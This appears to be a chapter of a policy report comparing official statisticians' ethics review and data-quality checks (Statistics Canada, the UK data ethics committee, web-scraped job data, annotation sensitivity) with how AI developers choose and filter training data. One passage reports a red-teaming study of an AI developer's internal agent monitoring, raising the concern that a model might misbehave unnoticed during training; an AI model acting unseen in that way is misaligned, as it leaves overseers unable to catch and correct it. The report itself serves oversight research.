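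A general web crawl is harder to fit into this procedure. The developer could set a goal for each part of it, such as better answers in a language that the model handles badly, but would still want much of the rest for general knowledge. Developers would reply that breadth makes the model useful, which is a fair argument for including encyclopaedias, software manuals and court rulings on companies. The commissioner's test wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to personal information. The developer would need a specific reason only for pages that are largely about private individuals, and could leave them out if it had none. It would still need to filter personal details scattered through other pages.

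### The European test for AI developers

A developer that trains on personal data in the EU usually relies on the "legitimate interests" ground in the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion explains how this ground applies to AI models. The developer must pass all three stages of the legitimate interests test.

The developer first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The board's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users. Two months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a purely commercial interest can qualify. Developers can therefore pass this step fairly easily. Statistics Canada failed the equivalent step twice, under a Canadian test that requires a pressing public goal.

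The next stage is necessity. Authorities ask whether the processing would achieve the developer's interest, and whether the developer could achieve it with less personal data or none. How strict the test is depends on how the developer has described that interest. A regulator can ask why a developer building a fraud-detection tool needs holiday photographs. But if the interest is a general assistant that knows about everything, any smaller corpus can look like a worse alternative. The Cologne court accepted an argument of this kind when it let Meta train on public posts.

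Finally, the authorities weigh the interest against people's rights. They consider how sensitive the data are, where they came from, what the model might do later, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Someone who posted a text publicly may still not have expected it. A developer can improve its case by leaving out risky sources, obeying robots.txt and letting people object before training begins. The authorities therefore decide at this balancing stage much of what the Canadian commissioner decides by examining the goal, and the outcome is harder to predict.

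In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR to confirm that developing and operating AI can rest on legitimate interests. The proposal would keep the balancing test, have developers minimise data when they select sources, and give people an unconditional right to object. It would make the legal ground more certain without requiring a narrower goal.

### Who caught the problem

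Statistics Canada's internal review did not catch the problem. The agency approved its own credit project. Its supplement on the bank project was two and a half pages long and was finished near the end of October 2018, after the letters had gone out. Outside statisticians and the agency's advisory committee on methods had also reviewed the projects, but they were checking whether the projects would be effective.

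Before the affair, the commissioner's office had discussed the agency's growing use of administrative data and had recommended that Statistics Canada consider data stripped of identities. The office also received the credit supplement in March 2018, months before the press reports. According to the commissioner, the agency did not reveal the scale of its plans in the early talks. The chief statistician told the senators that the bank project's design had included the office's "input and guidance". Both accounts may be true, since an office can advise on a general plan without learning how many people it covers.

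The banks slowed their project down. They had been discussing it with the agency since April and objected to the security risk, the cost and the lack of a clear legal basis. Their association told senators that it was surprised by the October letters. But The Logic's *Statistics Canada asked banks in August to disclose the collection* reports that the agency had briefed banking officials in June and August and asked the banks to tell customers when the pilot began. The banks had not told the public, nor had they handed over any data. TransUnion, by contrast, accepted the agency's authority and transferred millions of records.

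Press reports stopped both projects. Within a week more than 20,000 people had signed a petition against the bank project, and FIPA's *Two pieces of scotch tape that show why Statistics Canada doesn't care* (2018) reports that more than 400 asked the agency for their own records. The agency had published its credit assessment online, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it until journalists wrote about the collection. The commissioner's investigation then produced a detailed account of what was wrong and two years of pressure to fix it, which the press could not have done.

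The commissioner could only recommend changes. CTV News' *StatCan didn't break the law by collecting banking data, privacy watchdog says* reports that the commissioner asked for powers to issue binding orders and inspect organisations before anyone complained. The Canadian Statistics Advisory Council (2022), which advises on the national statistical system, objected to later proposals to strengthen the office, calling the suggested powers over technical statistical matters "excessive". It wanted statisticians and privacy officials to govern these matters together. Statisticians are better placed to judge how large a sample has to be, but they are less obviously the right people to decide how much privacy a statistic is worth. Statistics Canada's own assessment had hardly discussed that question.

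European regulators do have binding powers, and they have delayed a developer's training before it began. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. It had told users about the plan, and privacy campaigners had filed complaints in several countries. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after lengthening the notice period and making it easier to object. The regulator could intervene in time because people had learned of the plan before training began.

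A developer that buys data can't count on the seller to object as the banks did. The banks risked losing their customers' trust and would have gained nothing by giving Statistics Canada the data. A company that sells its users' posts earns money from the sale, and its users may never hear of it.

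## Review by an ethics committee

Statistics Canada approved its own collection of credit records in 2018, and outsiders found the faults only after the data had arrived. An ethics committee can raise objections earlier, while a team can still change its plans. British official statisticians have had such a committee since 2015, the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee. It tells the National Statistician, the government's principal adviser on statistics, whether particular uses of data are ethical and serve the public good.

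### How the UK committee works

The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, sets out six principles in the committee's terms of reference (*National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee (NSDEC)*, 2025). A project should serve the public good, keep people's information confidential and secure, use sound methods, obey the law, take account of the public's views, and be open about what it does. Whitworth, in *National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee*, explains that researchers who claim a public benefit should describe the better decisions their statistics might lead to.

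The committee has an independent chair and at least five other members, including experts and lay people. No more than four members may come from government. A meeting needs four members, including the chair or a stand-in, so a chair and three officials could hold a valid meeting, but the membership list of December 2025 has a chair and six experts, with no officials. Members advise by consensus. They meet four times a year and handle urgent proposals by correspondence, and the Authority publishes the minutes.

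### Sorting projects by risk

Four meetings a year are too few for every project, so most teams start with a self-assessment form. ONS requires staff who acquire data to use the form, consult the committee, or both. The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidelines on using the ethics self-assessment process* describes the steps:

1. The team describes the project and justifies each data source.
2. It marks whether the project links datasets, uses sensitive personal data or patients' records, or concerns groups at risk of discrimination or disadvantage. Each of these affects the final score.
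3. It answers 22 items on matters such as consent, bias, security and public access to the results. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, and the team gives a reason for it.
4. The form averages the scores and rates the project as low, average or high risk.
5. The Authority's data ethics staff read the form, and even a low-risk project needs their confirmation before it starts. If a team can't reduce a high risk, its project goes to the committee.

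An average can hide a serious fault. A project that scored 1 on 21 items and 3 on consent would average about 1.1. The form therefore sets a limit for each item and highlights any answer that reaches it. The limit is usually the worst answer, but for the item on public good it is the middle one, because a team should know the benefit of its work before starting.

The UK Statistics Authority also has a checklist for data from other organisations, *Using Data from Third Parties for Research and Statistics*. A team should be able to show that its analysis needs each variable it requests. It should find out whether people know that the company supplying their data shares it, and whether the company applies opt-outs accurately. It should also consider the company's motives and how the public would see the partnership. An AI developer could put most of these questions to the seller of a forum's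 archive, and would learn a lot even if the seller couldn't answer them.

### Web and commercial data before the committee

The committee discussed three proposals of this kind at one meeting, whose minutes are in the UK Statistics Authority's *Seventh Meeting of the National Statistician’s Data Ethics Advisory Committee* (2017).

National Records of Scotland, which produces the country's population figures, wanted to use data from companies such as credit reference agencies. Government records often count too many men aged 30 to 59, perhaps because some have left the country without telling anyone, and credit data could show who was still active there. The ethics committee saw the benefit but was uneasy about companies profiting from data that people had supplied for credit checks, and questioned whether consent to a credit check covered anything else. It asked for major revisions, including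 that the Scottish team find out what the tax and benefits departments could provide and talk to the other British statistical offices before considering buying any data. Statistics Canada took its credit records the following year without an outside review of this kind.

ONS also brought its draft guidance on web scraping to the committee. Staff had found it hard to check terms and conditions, or get owners' consent, when they took a little data from each of many websites. Members supported the guidance in general but sent it back for more work. They wanted a clear definition of personal data, and a rule that any proposal to scrape such data must come to the committee first. They also suggested using machine learning to read websites' terms.

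The advice was firmer by the following year. *Better Scraping Better Statistics* (2018), a presentation from the Government Analysis Function, the British government's network of analysts, says that statisticians must publish a scraping policy, identify themselves, give a contact, and stop when a site's owner asks. They must always seek ethical review before scraping information about people. The committee thus set general rules for scraping and reviewed only the sensitive cases itself, an approach that a developer crawling millions of sites could also take.

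The last proposal used the locations that people had attached to photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to estimate where tourists go. The team removed identifiers, grouped the data around landmarks and didn't download the photographs. Members were divided. Some doubted that people who shared a location had knowingly agreed to its reuse, and others worried about children who had opened accounts against the site's rules. The committee let the feasibility work continue but asked for a paper explaining how the work met each principle before ONS produced statistics from it. ONS now has a social media policy based on the committee's principles.

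The committee was easier on a more recent applicant. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes, in September 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a British government unit, proposed linking education records to measures of social connection from Meta's platforms. Members were concerned that Meta might gain financially while the people in the data did not benefit. The researcher replied that Meta would not be involved after supplying the data, and that nobody would publish results for individual schools.

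A member of the secretariat asked whether there was ethical as well as legal consent. The researcher answered that Harvard University's ethics board had approved the proposal and had probably considered this. That answer was weak, since the researcher was only guessing at what the board had discussed. The committee gave its broad support.

### What the committee changes

In the recent minutes, the committee's review most clearly affected the Safety During Childhood Survey, in which ONS plans to ask children about abuse. In January 2025 the team was preparing a pilot in one school. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes, the team had dropped the youngest pupils, aged 11 and 12, and the committee supported this. Members asked what would happen if a child used the anonymous questionnaire as a cry for help. The team said that worrying answers would bring up messages about where to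 get support, though nobody could trace the answers to the child.

By September the team had paused the school work until it finished an online pilot. It attributed the decision to feedback from the committee and from the ethics committee of the NSPCC, a children's charity, and to its own review of the year.

Other projects go through review with no recorded changes. In March 2026 census staff presented a plan to send text-message reminders during the 2027 census test, which covers 220,000 households in England and Wales. The messages would contain no personal details and would let people opt out. According to the UK Statistics Authority, members asked about people with hidden phones, presumably including victims of domestic abuse, for whom an unexpected message could be dangerous. The team replied that the official datasets it would use to match phone numbers to addresses were unlikely to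 include such phones. The committee praised the proposal and encouraged the team to keep vulnerable people in mind. The only action in the minutes was to forward an absent member's comments.

The committee refused no proposals at six of the seven meetings it held between July 2024 and March 2026. The self-assessment and early advice may remove or improve bad projects before a meeting. The committee may also find it hard to say no because it works by consensus and meets the same teams repeatedly. The published minutes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they cover little of the advice that teams get beforehand.

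A later check on whether teams did what they promised would help. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Data Ethics Advisory Committee Minutes 23 July 2024* (2024) shows that such reviews had lapsed that year, largely for lack of staff. They resumed in October. According to the UK Statistics Authority, a reviewer reported in April 2025 on four projects that had used the self-assessment. Three had complied, and the fourth had not gone ahead. The reviewer warned that a team could change its methods after approval without telling anyone, and that only a random check would then find the change.

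### How independent the committee is

The committee's terms of reference don't oblige the National Statistician to follow its advice, or to explain a decision to ignore it. The Authority's legal and data staff organise the meetings and help to oversee the appointment of members. The present chair, Helen Boaden, a former director of BBC News, used to sit on the Authority's board. Even so, the committee is more independent than it was in 2017, when its chair was an ONS executive.

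Simplification could also weaken ethics review. The UK Statistics Authority is merging ethics questions into a single application form for accredited researchers, which would replace the self-assessment for their projects. The Authority's minutes of December 2025 record members' concern that the new form should still make applicants reflect.

In July 2024 the National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, told committee members that ONS's licence to operate depended in some ways on their work. He left in May 2025. His stand-in stepped down that December, and in March 2026 the committee was reporting to two interim leaders because the post was vacant. The government filled it in September, according to *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician*. The committee kept meeting during the vacancy, but advice has less influence when nobody is permanently responsible for acting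 on it.

### Canada's secretariat and advisory council

Statistics Canada created two bodies after its controversy. Employees in its Data Ethics Secretariat review every proposed new project or acquisition before it goes ahead, according to the agency's *Leading with integrity*. The external Advisory Council on Ethics and Modernization of Microdata Access gives broader advice.

R.-Maranda (2024) explains the secretariat's method in *The Foundations of Ethical Reviews at Statistics Canada*. Reviewers collect information under six principles, much like the British ones, and then decide whether any weakness outweighs the project's strengths. They may not assume that a project is justified or fill gaps in its documents with their own guesses. They can accept a project, ask for a better justification, require changes to the project, or recommend that it stop. Recommendations have to be definite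 actions, unlike the British committee's encouragement to the census team, so reviewers should avoid phrases such as "Please consider".

The secretariat also rejects vague claims of benefit. R.-Maranda gives the example of a claim that an acquisition will fill "data gaps" and support fairness in decision making. He points out that some missing data, such as the number of birthday parties held last weekend, isn't needed. A team has to give at least one concrete example of how the data could benefit individual Canadians. This requirement addresses the fault that the privacy commissioner found in the bank project.

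The council has six outside members, according to Statistics Canada, and its chair is a former interim privacy commissioner. It is meant to meet twice a year, but it met only ten times between July 2019 and April 2026, and the April 2026 meeting was its first in sixteen months. Statistics Canada's *Advisory Council on Ethics and Modernization of Microdata Access* (2026) covers that meeting, which dealt with three large subjects in two hours.

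One proposal was a registry of everybody in Canada, built from existing records. The agency's research had found that the public supported the idea but did not want the registry to include private, financial or social media data. Council members backed the registry and recommended that the agency make sure nobody used it for population surveillance. In the list of recommendations at the end of the minutes, this became "the judicious and secure use of a person registry". The shorter version is much easier to satisfy, and the secretariat's reviewers should avoid such wording.

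### Developers' reviews and outside boards

AI developers reveal little about who decides whether to use a dataset. IBM, whose models are smaller than the frontier developers', described a clearance process in 2023 for its Granite models. Staff had to record a dataset's source, licence and intended use, and get approval before anyone trained on it. Court filings that became public in January 2025 show a less formal decision at Meta. Some employees had objected to using LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to an internal document, the AI team had approval to use it after the question went up to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Outsiders learned of the objections only after authors sued Meta.

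The British government's chief technology officer, David Knott, told the UK committee about AI ethics in practice at two companies he had seen, which he didn't name. At a global bank, an existing chain of responsibility made it clear who answered for each use of AI, and staff training helped the bank adopt AI faster. A large technology company had the expertise to test for bias and employed a staff philosopher, but didn't always welcome opposing views about risk. Neither example was specifically about training data.

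Several technology companies have tried outside boards, which ended in different ways:

- **Google's advisory council (2019).** Google announced eight outside members and cancelled the council about a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of them.
- **DeepMind's health reviewers (2016–2018).** DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invited a panel to examine its health work and publish reports. The panel ended when Google absorbed the health team. A London hospital trust had begun sending DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients before the panel existed, and in 2017 the data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law.
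- **Axon's ethics board (2022).** Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for an armed drone after most of its board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project.

DeepMind's panel most resembled a statistical ethics committee because it could publish its criticisms, but it was set up too late to question the transfer. Axon's board had an effect only because its members were willing to resign. Each of the three bodies depended on the company that set it up.

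Outside evaluators now have more access to frontier developers than any of these boards did. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement *An update on independent evaluators* describes giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

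These evaluators study whether models are dangerous and whether a developer can control them. Some of that work covers training. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, when the tests began, which raised the concern that a model might misbehave unnoticed during training. But no evaluator seems to have published a review of where a frontier developer's training data came from or whether the people in them had consented. Evaluators with access like an employee's might be able to do such a review, if their agreement with the developer covered it.

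### What gives a review force

Early review matters even more for AI developers than for statistical offices, because developers can't reliably remove data from a model after training. The British committee could send the Scottish team back to government sources because nobody had bought the credit records yet. Statistics Canada finished its assessment of the bank project after writing to the banks, when changing course meant backing down in public. A developer could keep each new dataset out of its training system until a reviewer had approved it, and with a form like the British one, most datasets wouldn't need a meeting.

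Reviewers also have more influence when outsiders can read their reasons. Members of the UK committee sign a confidentiality agreement, but the committee still publishes minutes of its discussions of named projects. A statistical office has few commercial secrets, however, and developers would object that minutes could reveal which data they were buying. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a better guide. On that model, a review board could publish its reasons, and the developer could remove a seller's name or a price but not the criticism.

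None of the statistical bodies here has much power if the agency refuses its advice. Even the Canadian secretariat, which can recommend that a project stop, consists of the agency's own employees. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, has more power. It can overturn the removal of a post, and Meta has promised to reply publicly to its wider recommendations within 60 days. An AI developer could make the same promise for recommendations about training data, and give members of its own board fixed terms that it couldn't cut short. The developer could still ignore the board, but it would have to explain why to the public, including its customers, regulators and employees.

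## Measuring the quality of web data

The British ethics committee expects statisticians to use sound methods, but it doesn't test their data. Testing web data is hard because the statisticians neither wrote the questions nor chose who would answer them. *Quality Guidelines for acquiring and using web scraped data* describes how to do it. Kowarik, Six and colleagues wrote the guidelines in February 2025 for the Web Intelligence Network, a joint project of European statistical offices, and no office has to follow them.

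### Choosing the sources

Kowarik and colleagues call everything that happens before collection "landscaping". A team catalogues the websites that might be useful, measures their quality and how easily a program can read them, and selects from them by stated criteria. In practice the steps overlap. A search engine already selects websites by ranking its results, and a team may discover during selection that it needs another measurement.

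The difficulty depends on whether the team needs every relevant website or only representative ones, and on whether it has information from outside the web. That makes four cases:

| | Every relevant website | Representative websites |
|---|---|---|
| **Only information from the web** | All the drone companies in a country | Job portals, which Eurostat scrapes centrally |
| **Outside information as well** | The website of each firm in the business register | Web shops of the clothing retailers with the highest turnover |

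A few searches are enough for clothing prices. The drone companies are the hardest case because nobody has a list of them. The team has to search in several ways, since each finds companies that the others miss, and then train software to separate drone companies from everyone else. Search results also vary with the searcher's location and history, which adds errors. A business register makes the job easier. Statistics Austria reads up to 25 pages of each candidate site to find a tax or company number, and can link about 40% of the sites to a firm.

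Each job portal needs a score based on two rankings. The first covers the portal itself, including who runs it, how many advertisements it carries and whether details such as working time have their own fields. The second covers the portal's popularity in Google searches, its stability in earlier rounds, and its coverage, meaning how closely its mix of occupations matches the mix in the Labour Force Survey. A portal in the best quarter of both rankings scores 1, and most countries scrape portals that score up to 2 or 3. A portal with very different positions in the two rankings gets the worst score, 5. Kowarik and colleagues criticise the coverage measure because the Labour Force Survey counts jobs that people already have. A survey of vacancies would probably be better.

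### What the checks found in job advertisements

Once the data arrive, the team has to say which population the data should describe. "All online job advertisements" and "all firms that advertise jobs online" sound similar but can give very different totals. A low count is also ambiguous, because a region with few advertisements may have few vacancies or employers who recruit in other ways.

Duplicates inflate the count, and they are hard to find when the same vacancy or flat appears on several sites in different words. German statisticians who scraped property portals had complete addresses for only about 23% of the listings. Kowarik and colleagues therefore suggest removing duplicates under a strict rule and again under a loose one, and publishing both rates as bounds.

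*Quality Assessment for the Statistical Use of Web Scraped Data* (Auno, Six and colleagues, 2024) tests the stability of Europe's job advertisement data in ten countries. It calls a portal "very relevant" if the portal supplied more than 5,000 advertisements in a year. Germany had 27 such portals in 2018, of which 17 were still in the data in 2021 and 10 in 2023. In Finland, the largest source of 2019 dropped to zero advertisements at the start of 2020.

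Such changes can hide what is happening in the labour market. Job vacancies in the official survey reached a low in the third quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, but Auno and colleagues found no dip in the number of advertisements in any of the countries. They also compared two versions of the dataset, which should have the same figures for past years. In the Netherlands the average difference per portal was small, between 0.6% and 3.4% for 2018 to 2022, but the difference for one portal reached 31%.

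For the last check, experts in eight countries each read 350 to 400 advertisements and judged whether the software had assigned the right occupation. The software was right for 62% of them in the broadest grouping, which has ten categories, and for 48% at the most detailed level. Auno and colleagues called this "insufficient" for producing statistics.

A second round, with about 300 advertisements per country, covered more variables. The software correctly identified working time in 68% of cases, location in 64%, broad occupation in 56%, the employer's industry in 31% and the required education in 25%. The fall in accuracy for occupation, from 62% to 56%, may be partly due to the change in countries, since only five took part in both rounds. The newer method of comparing numerical representations of advertisements and occupations may be more accurate, but it would need the same test.

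### Two frameworks for errors

Survey researchers have a standard list of what can go wrong, called total survey error. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, define its six types of error. Three concern what a survey measures and three concern whom it represents. They fit job advertisements fairly well:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
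| Validity | The variable doesn't capture the concept | A firm advertises a job that doesn't exist |
| Measurement | The recorded value differs from the true one | An advertisement gives the wrong working hours |
| Processing | Somebody or something mishandles the data | Software assigns the wrong occupation |
| Coverage | The list of units doesn't match the target population | The portals miss jobs that firms fill by word of mouth |
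| Sampling | A sample differs by chance from the population | Experts check 350 advertisements instead of all |
| Nonresponse | The units that don't take part differ from those that do | A large portal blocks the crawler |

Validity is often the hardest quality to check in web data. *Minimal guidelines and recommendations for implementation* (Kowarik, Daas and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch model that decides from a company's website whether the company is innovative. In a test, it classified 88% of companies correctly. It counted 19,276 (±190) larger innovative companies, close to the official survey's estimate of 19,916 (±960), which suggests that it measures innovation or something very like it. But nobody could fully explain why "agenda" was among the ten words that counted most towards a company being classified as innovative, and a similar attempt in Sweden failed.

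Puts and colleagues extend the list to machine learning. A training set is a sample of some population, people make mistakes when they label it, and both sampling and labelling errors bias the trained model's predictions. Other statisticians have objected that the categories translate poorly because they were designed for surveys. Puts and colleagues accept this, and also that many of the errors are hard to quantify. The list may still be useful as a set of questions, even where not every answer can be quantified.

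The quality framework for statistical algorithms is a separate list, which Yung and colleagues published in 2022 for statistical offices that use machine learning. It has five dimensions:

- **Explainability:** how well a person can understand the way the algorithm gets from its inputs to a prediction.
- **Accuracy:** how close the results are to the true values they are meant to measure.
- **Reproducibility:** whether somebody can get the same results again from the same data and algorithm.
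- **Timeliness:** how long it takes to produce a result, including the time to design and build the algorithm.
- **Cost effectiveness:** how good the results are for the money spent.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Schenk and Kern (2024) propose adding fairness as a sixth quality dimension. They would also check accuracy for each group, because a model can be accurate overall and still work badly for one group.

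### Checking a training-data filter by hand

An AI developer could adopt several of these checks unchanged. One is a register of sources that records, for each website, when the crawler visited, what it took and when access failed. Kowarik and colleagues ask for time stamps and a description of each dataset, and a crawler's logs already contain much of this. Another is version tracking, in which the developer compares how much text each website contributes to successive versions of its corpus and looks into sudden changes. AI developers also lose sources, as they did when more websites restricted AI crawlers in 2023 and 2024.

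The most useful check is to have people read a random sample. Suppose a developer has a filter that removes spam. Staff draw 1,000 pages at random from everything that went into the filter, decide for each page whether it is spam, and find that the filter made the right decision on 920. The estimated accuracy is 92%, and the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points.

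A random sample of a thousand pages gives practically the same margin of error whether the corpus has ten million pages or ten billion. One person can read the sample in about 17 hours, at a minute a page.

However, a single accuracy figure can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose the filter removed 100 of the 1,000 pages, and the staff would have kept 30 of those. They also find 50 spam pages among the 900 it kept. The filter made 80 mistakes, so its accuracy is 92%. But 30% of what it removed was good text, and it caught only 70 of the 120 spam pages, or 58%. A filter that removed nothing would have been 88% accurate.

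The estimate for removed pages is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 points, because it rests on only 100 pages. If the staff drew 500 pages from those the filter removed and 500 from those it kept, the margin would fall to about 4 points without any more reading. Statisticians call this stratifying, and Kowarik and colleagues recommend considering it by industry, region or type of job. A developer might stratify by language to detect a filter that works in English but not in Swahili.

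Some mistakes matter more than others. Kowarik and colleagues give the example of two industries with turnovers of €10.5 million and €4.7 million. If software wrongly moves a firm with a turnover of €4 million from the larger industry to the smaller, the smaller one appears to be the larger. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* describes how Spain's national statistical office finds such cases through selective editing. Statisticians multiply the expected error in each record by the number of units it represents, and staff check the records with the highest scores. A developer could do the same with websites, first checking those where a wrong decision by the filter would add or remove the most text.

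### The answer depends on how one asks

The margin of 1.7 points covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the staff's labels are correct, or at least that another reasonable way of labelling would give much the same result.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and assigned each person at random to one of five versions of the task. All five used the same definitions, but one showed both questions on one screen, while the others split them across screens or rounds. Depending on the version, 26.8% to 33.5% of labels marked hate speech, and 51.6% to 59.0% marked offensive language. The one-screen version gave the lowest figure for both. It needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common.

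The differences carried over to models trained on the labels. In detecting offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets. The gap is modest, and the one-screen model was not the worst at detecting hate speech.

Developers increasingly use language models for labelling. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven models, with 12 versions of the task and three runs of each. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same version, 0.76 when the version changed, and 0.54 when the models were compared with the majority of human labellers.

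The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. On identical tweets, GPT-5.4 found it in 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini in 39.8%. An ordinary calculation for 3,000 tweets gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for the share that is offensive. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between runs, task versions and models, the margin rose to 12.8 points. The variance grew 77-fold, so the estimate from 3,000 tweets was about as precise as one from 39 tweets would be if the labelling method made no difference.

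People are also sensitive to the task, but less so than models. Across versions that didn't ask for a confidence score, Reiter and colleagues found that models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are rough because people and models did not get identical versions. Asking a model how sure it was didn't help much either, because its confidence predicted whether it would repeat its answer better than it predicted whether people would agree.

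These figures describe the share of offensive tweets, not the accuracy of a filter, so nobody can scale up the 1.7 points by the same factor. Hate speech is also a matter of judgement, and results from a filter for broken page code would probably vary much less. But many of the filters developers care about, such as those for quality, toxicity or educational value, also depend on judgement. A developer could have the sample labelled in several reasonable ways and publish the range of results.

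### A corpus without a target population

Puts and colleagues borrow an example from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who used a bolt-making machine to separate two questions. A buyer may want to know how many of the 100 bolts in a box are defective. That number is fixed, and the buyer can find it by checking every bolt or estimate it from a sample. The machine's owner may instead want to know how often it will produce a defective bolt in future, which requires assumptions about how the machine works. Official statistics mostly answer the first kind of question.

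Checking a filter by hand describes only the corpus, which is a finite set of pages. It can show how much spam the corpus contains, but not whether the corpus contains what it should. To judge that, a developer would need to compare the corpus with a target population, and there is no agreed one. It could be the public web, everything people have written, or the requests that users will send. The choice affects whether a corpus seems representative. Roughly half of all websites are in English, but fewer than one person in five speaks it, so a corpus that is half English would match the web but greatly overrepresent English speakers.

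Statistical offices can avoid representation errors by scraping selectively from a list, as they do with the business register. *Statistical scraping* (ten Bosch, Kowarik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from tourism statistics, in which statisticians choose some hotels in each star category from a national star-rating site and scrape only those. A team that starts from a list of units can also calculate the share of the population that the web source misses. Bulk scraping "invites representation errors" when the scraped pages determine the population.

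Developers instead judge data by whether it makes the model better. Schenk and Kern describe this as the general habit of machine learning. Researchers test several models on unseen data and keep the best one, whereas traditional statisticians try to estimate facts about a population. FineWeb's builders chose their filters this way, by comparing small models trained on differently filtered versions of the corpus.

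Checking data by hand and testing the models trained on it can lead to opposite decisions. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a step that deletes lines of text that recur too often. When staff read the output, they found that the step removed good text along with menus and cookie warnings. Meta kept it because the models trained on the result did much better. A statistician who saw only the hand check might have dropped the step, which would have been a mistake for Meta's purpose. A representative sample of the web isn't the goal anyway, since it would contain a lot of spam.

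But the tests that developers use are also samples whose contents somebody chose, so the score may not fall when a filter harms people whom the tests leave out. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google had filtered with a list of banned words. The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those it identified as white-aligned English. The same count of removals by group would work on any corpus.

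Test scores are also unreliable if the questions or answers have leaked into the training data. Schenk and Kern warn that leaks can be subtle, for instance when researchers use the test data to fill gaps in the training data.

### The survey researchers' reply

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, accept that a training set has a different goal from a survey. A survey estimates how many people find a post offensive, while a labelled training set teaches a model to predict labels for posts it hasn't seen. They argue that a developer still needs accurate answers from a suitable range of people. The labels taken together should reflect the public's opinion, though no single label has to.

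Some of Eckman and colleagues' advice comes from questionnaire design. A thirteen-year-old should be able to read the instructions, and developers should test them on a few labellers first. Labellers should see items in random order, because in one experiment they flagged fewer tweets as they went on. Developers can record how long labellers spend on each screen to identify those who click through without reading. The researchers called many of these points hypotheses, since hardly anyone had tested them on labelling tasks.

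Survey researchers also correct for unbalanced groups of respondents, usually by weighting their answers. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), which followed *Position*, applies this correction to training data. Suppose women are half of the population but only a quarter of the labellers. In a survey, each woman's answer would count three times as much as each man's. PAIR gets a similar effect by repeating labels from the underrepresented group in the training set, so the developer doesn't have to collect more. The paper also reports that models perform worse when trained on unrepresentative groups of labellers than on representative ones.

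Weighting requires a decision about which population the data should represent. Eckman (2025) listed "What population do we weight to?" among the questions that need more research. A company that sells a chatbot in 100 countries could weight to its customers, all adults, or the people the chatbot's answers affect.

Labellers can disagree because someone made an error or because several interpretations are valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases and offers a way to tell whether a dataset's task has one right answer or several valid ones. A developer can combine the labels into one when there is a single right answer, but doing so for other tasks erases a real difference of opinion.

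The survey researchers' reply is strongest where people label data or judge a model's answers, because a developer can choose those people. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that about 40 contractors did this work. The reply is much weaker for the trillions of words of web text that a model is first trained on, because nobody selected the authors.

### What developers publish about their filters

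The system cards and model cards for the leading closed models have given little information about filtering. In 2025 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 mentioned deduplication and data classification. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed deduplication and filtering for safety and quality, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned filters that reduce personal information. None reported how much text each filter removed or how often it was wrong.

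Developers that release their models' weights have explained more. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes each stage of its data cleaning, including classifiers that pick out high-quality pages. Alibaba's Qwen3 report mentions software that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety. Neither gives error rates for these labels.

FineWeb's builders did publish a score for the classifier behind a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They had a Llama 3 model rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. On pages it hadn't seen, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of its selections that were right with the share of the right pages it found. "Right" here means matching Llama's ratings, not teachers' judgments. Given what Reiter and colleagues found, another model or another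 wording of the request might have favoured different pages.

Some companies also publish experiments on filtering. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a small model's training data. The model's advantage over guessing on a test of such knowledge fell by about a third, with no significant loss on harmless tasks. Anthropic judged the filter by its effect on the model, which it could not have measured by checking pages by hand alone. For a filter meant to remove personal details or hateful text, an error rate with a margin of error would show outsiders how well it works while revealing much less to competitors than a list of sources.

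## Protecting people in what is published

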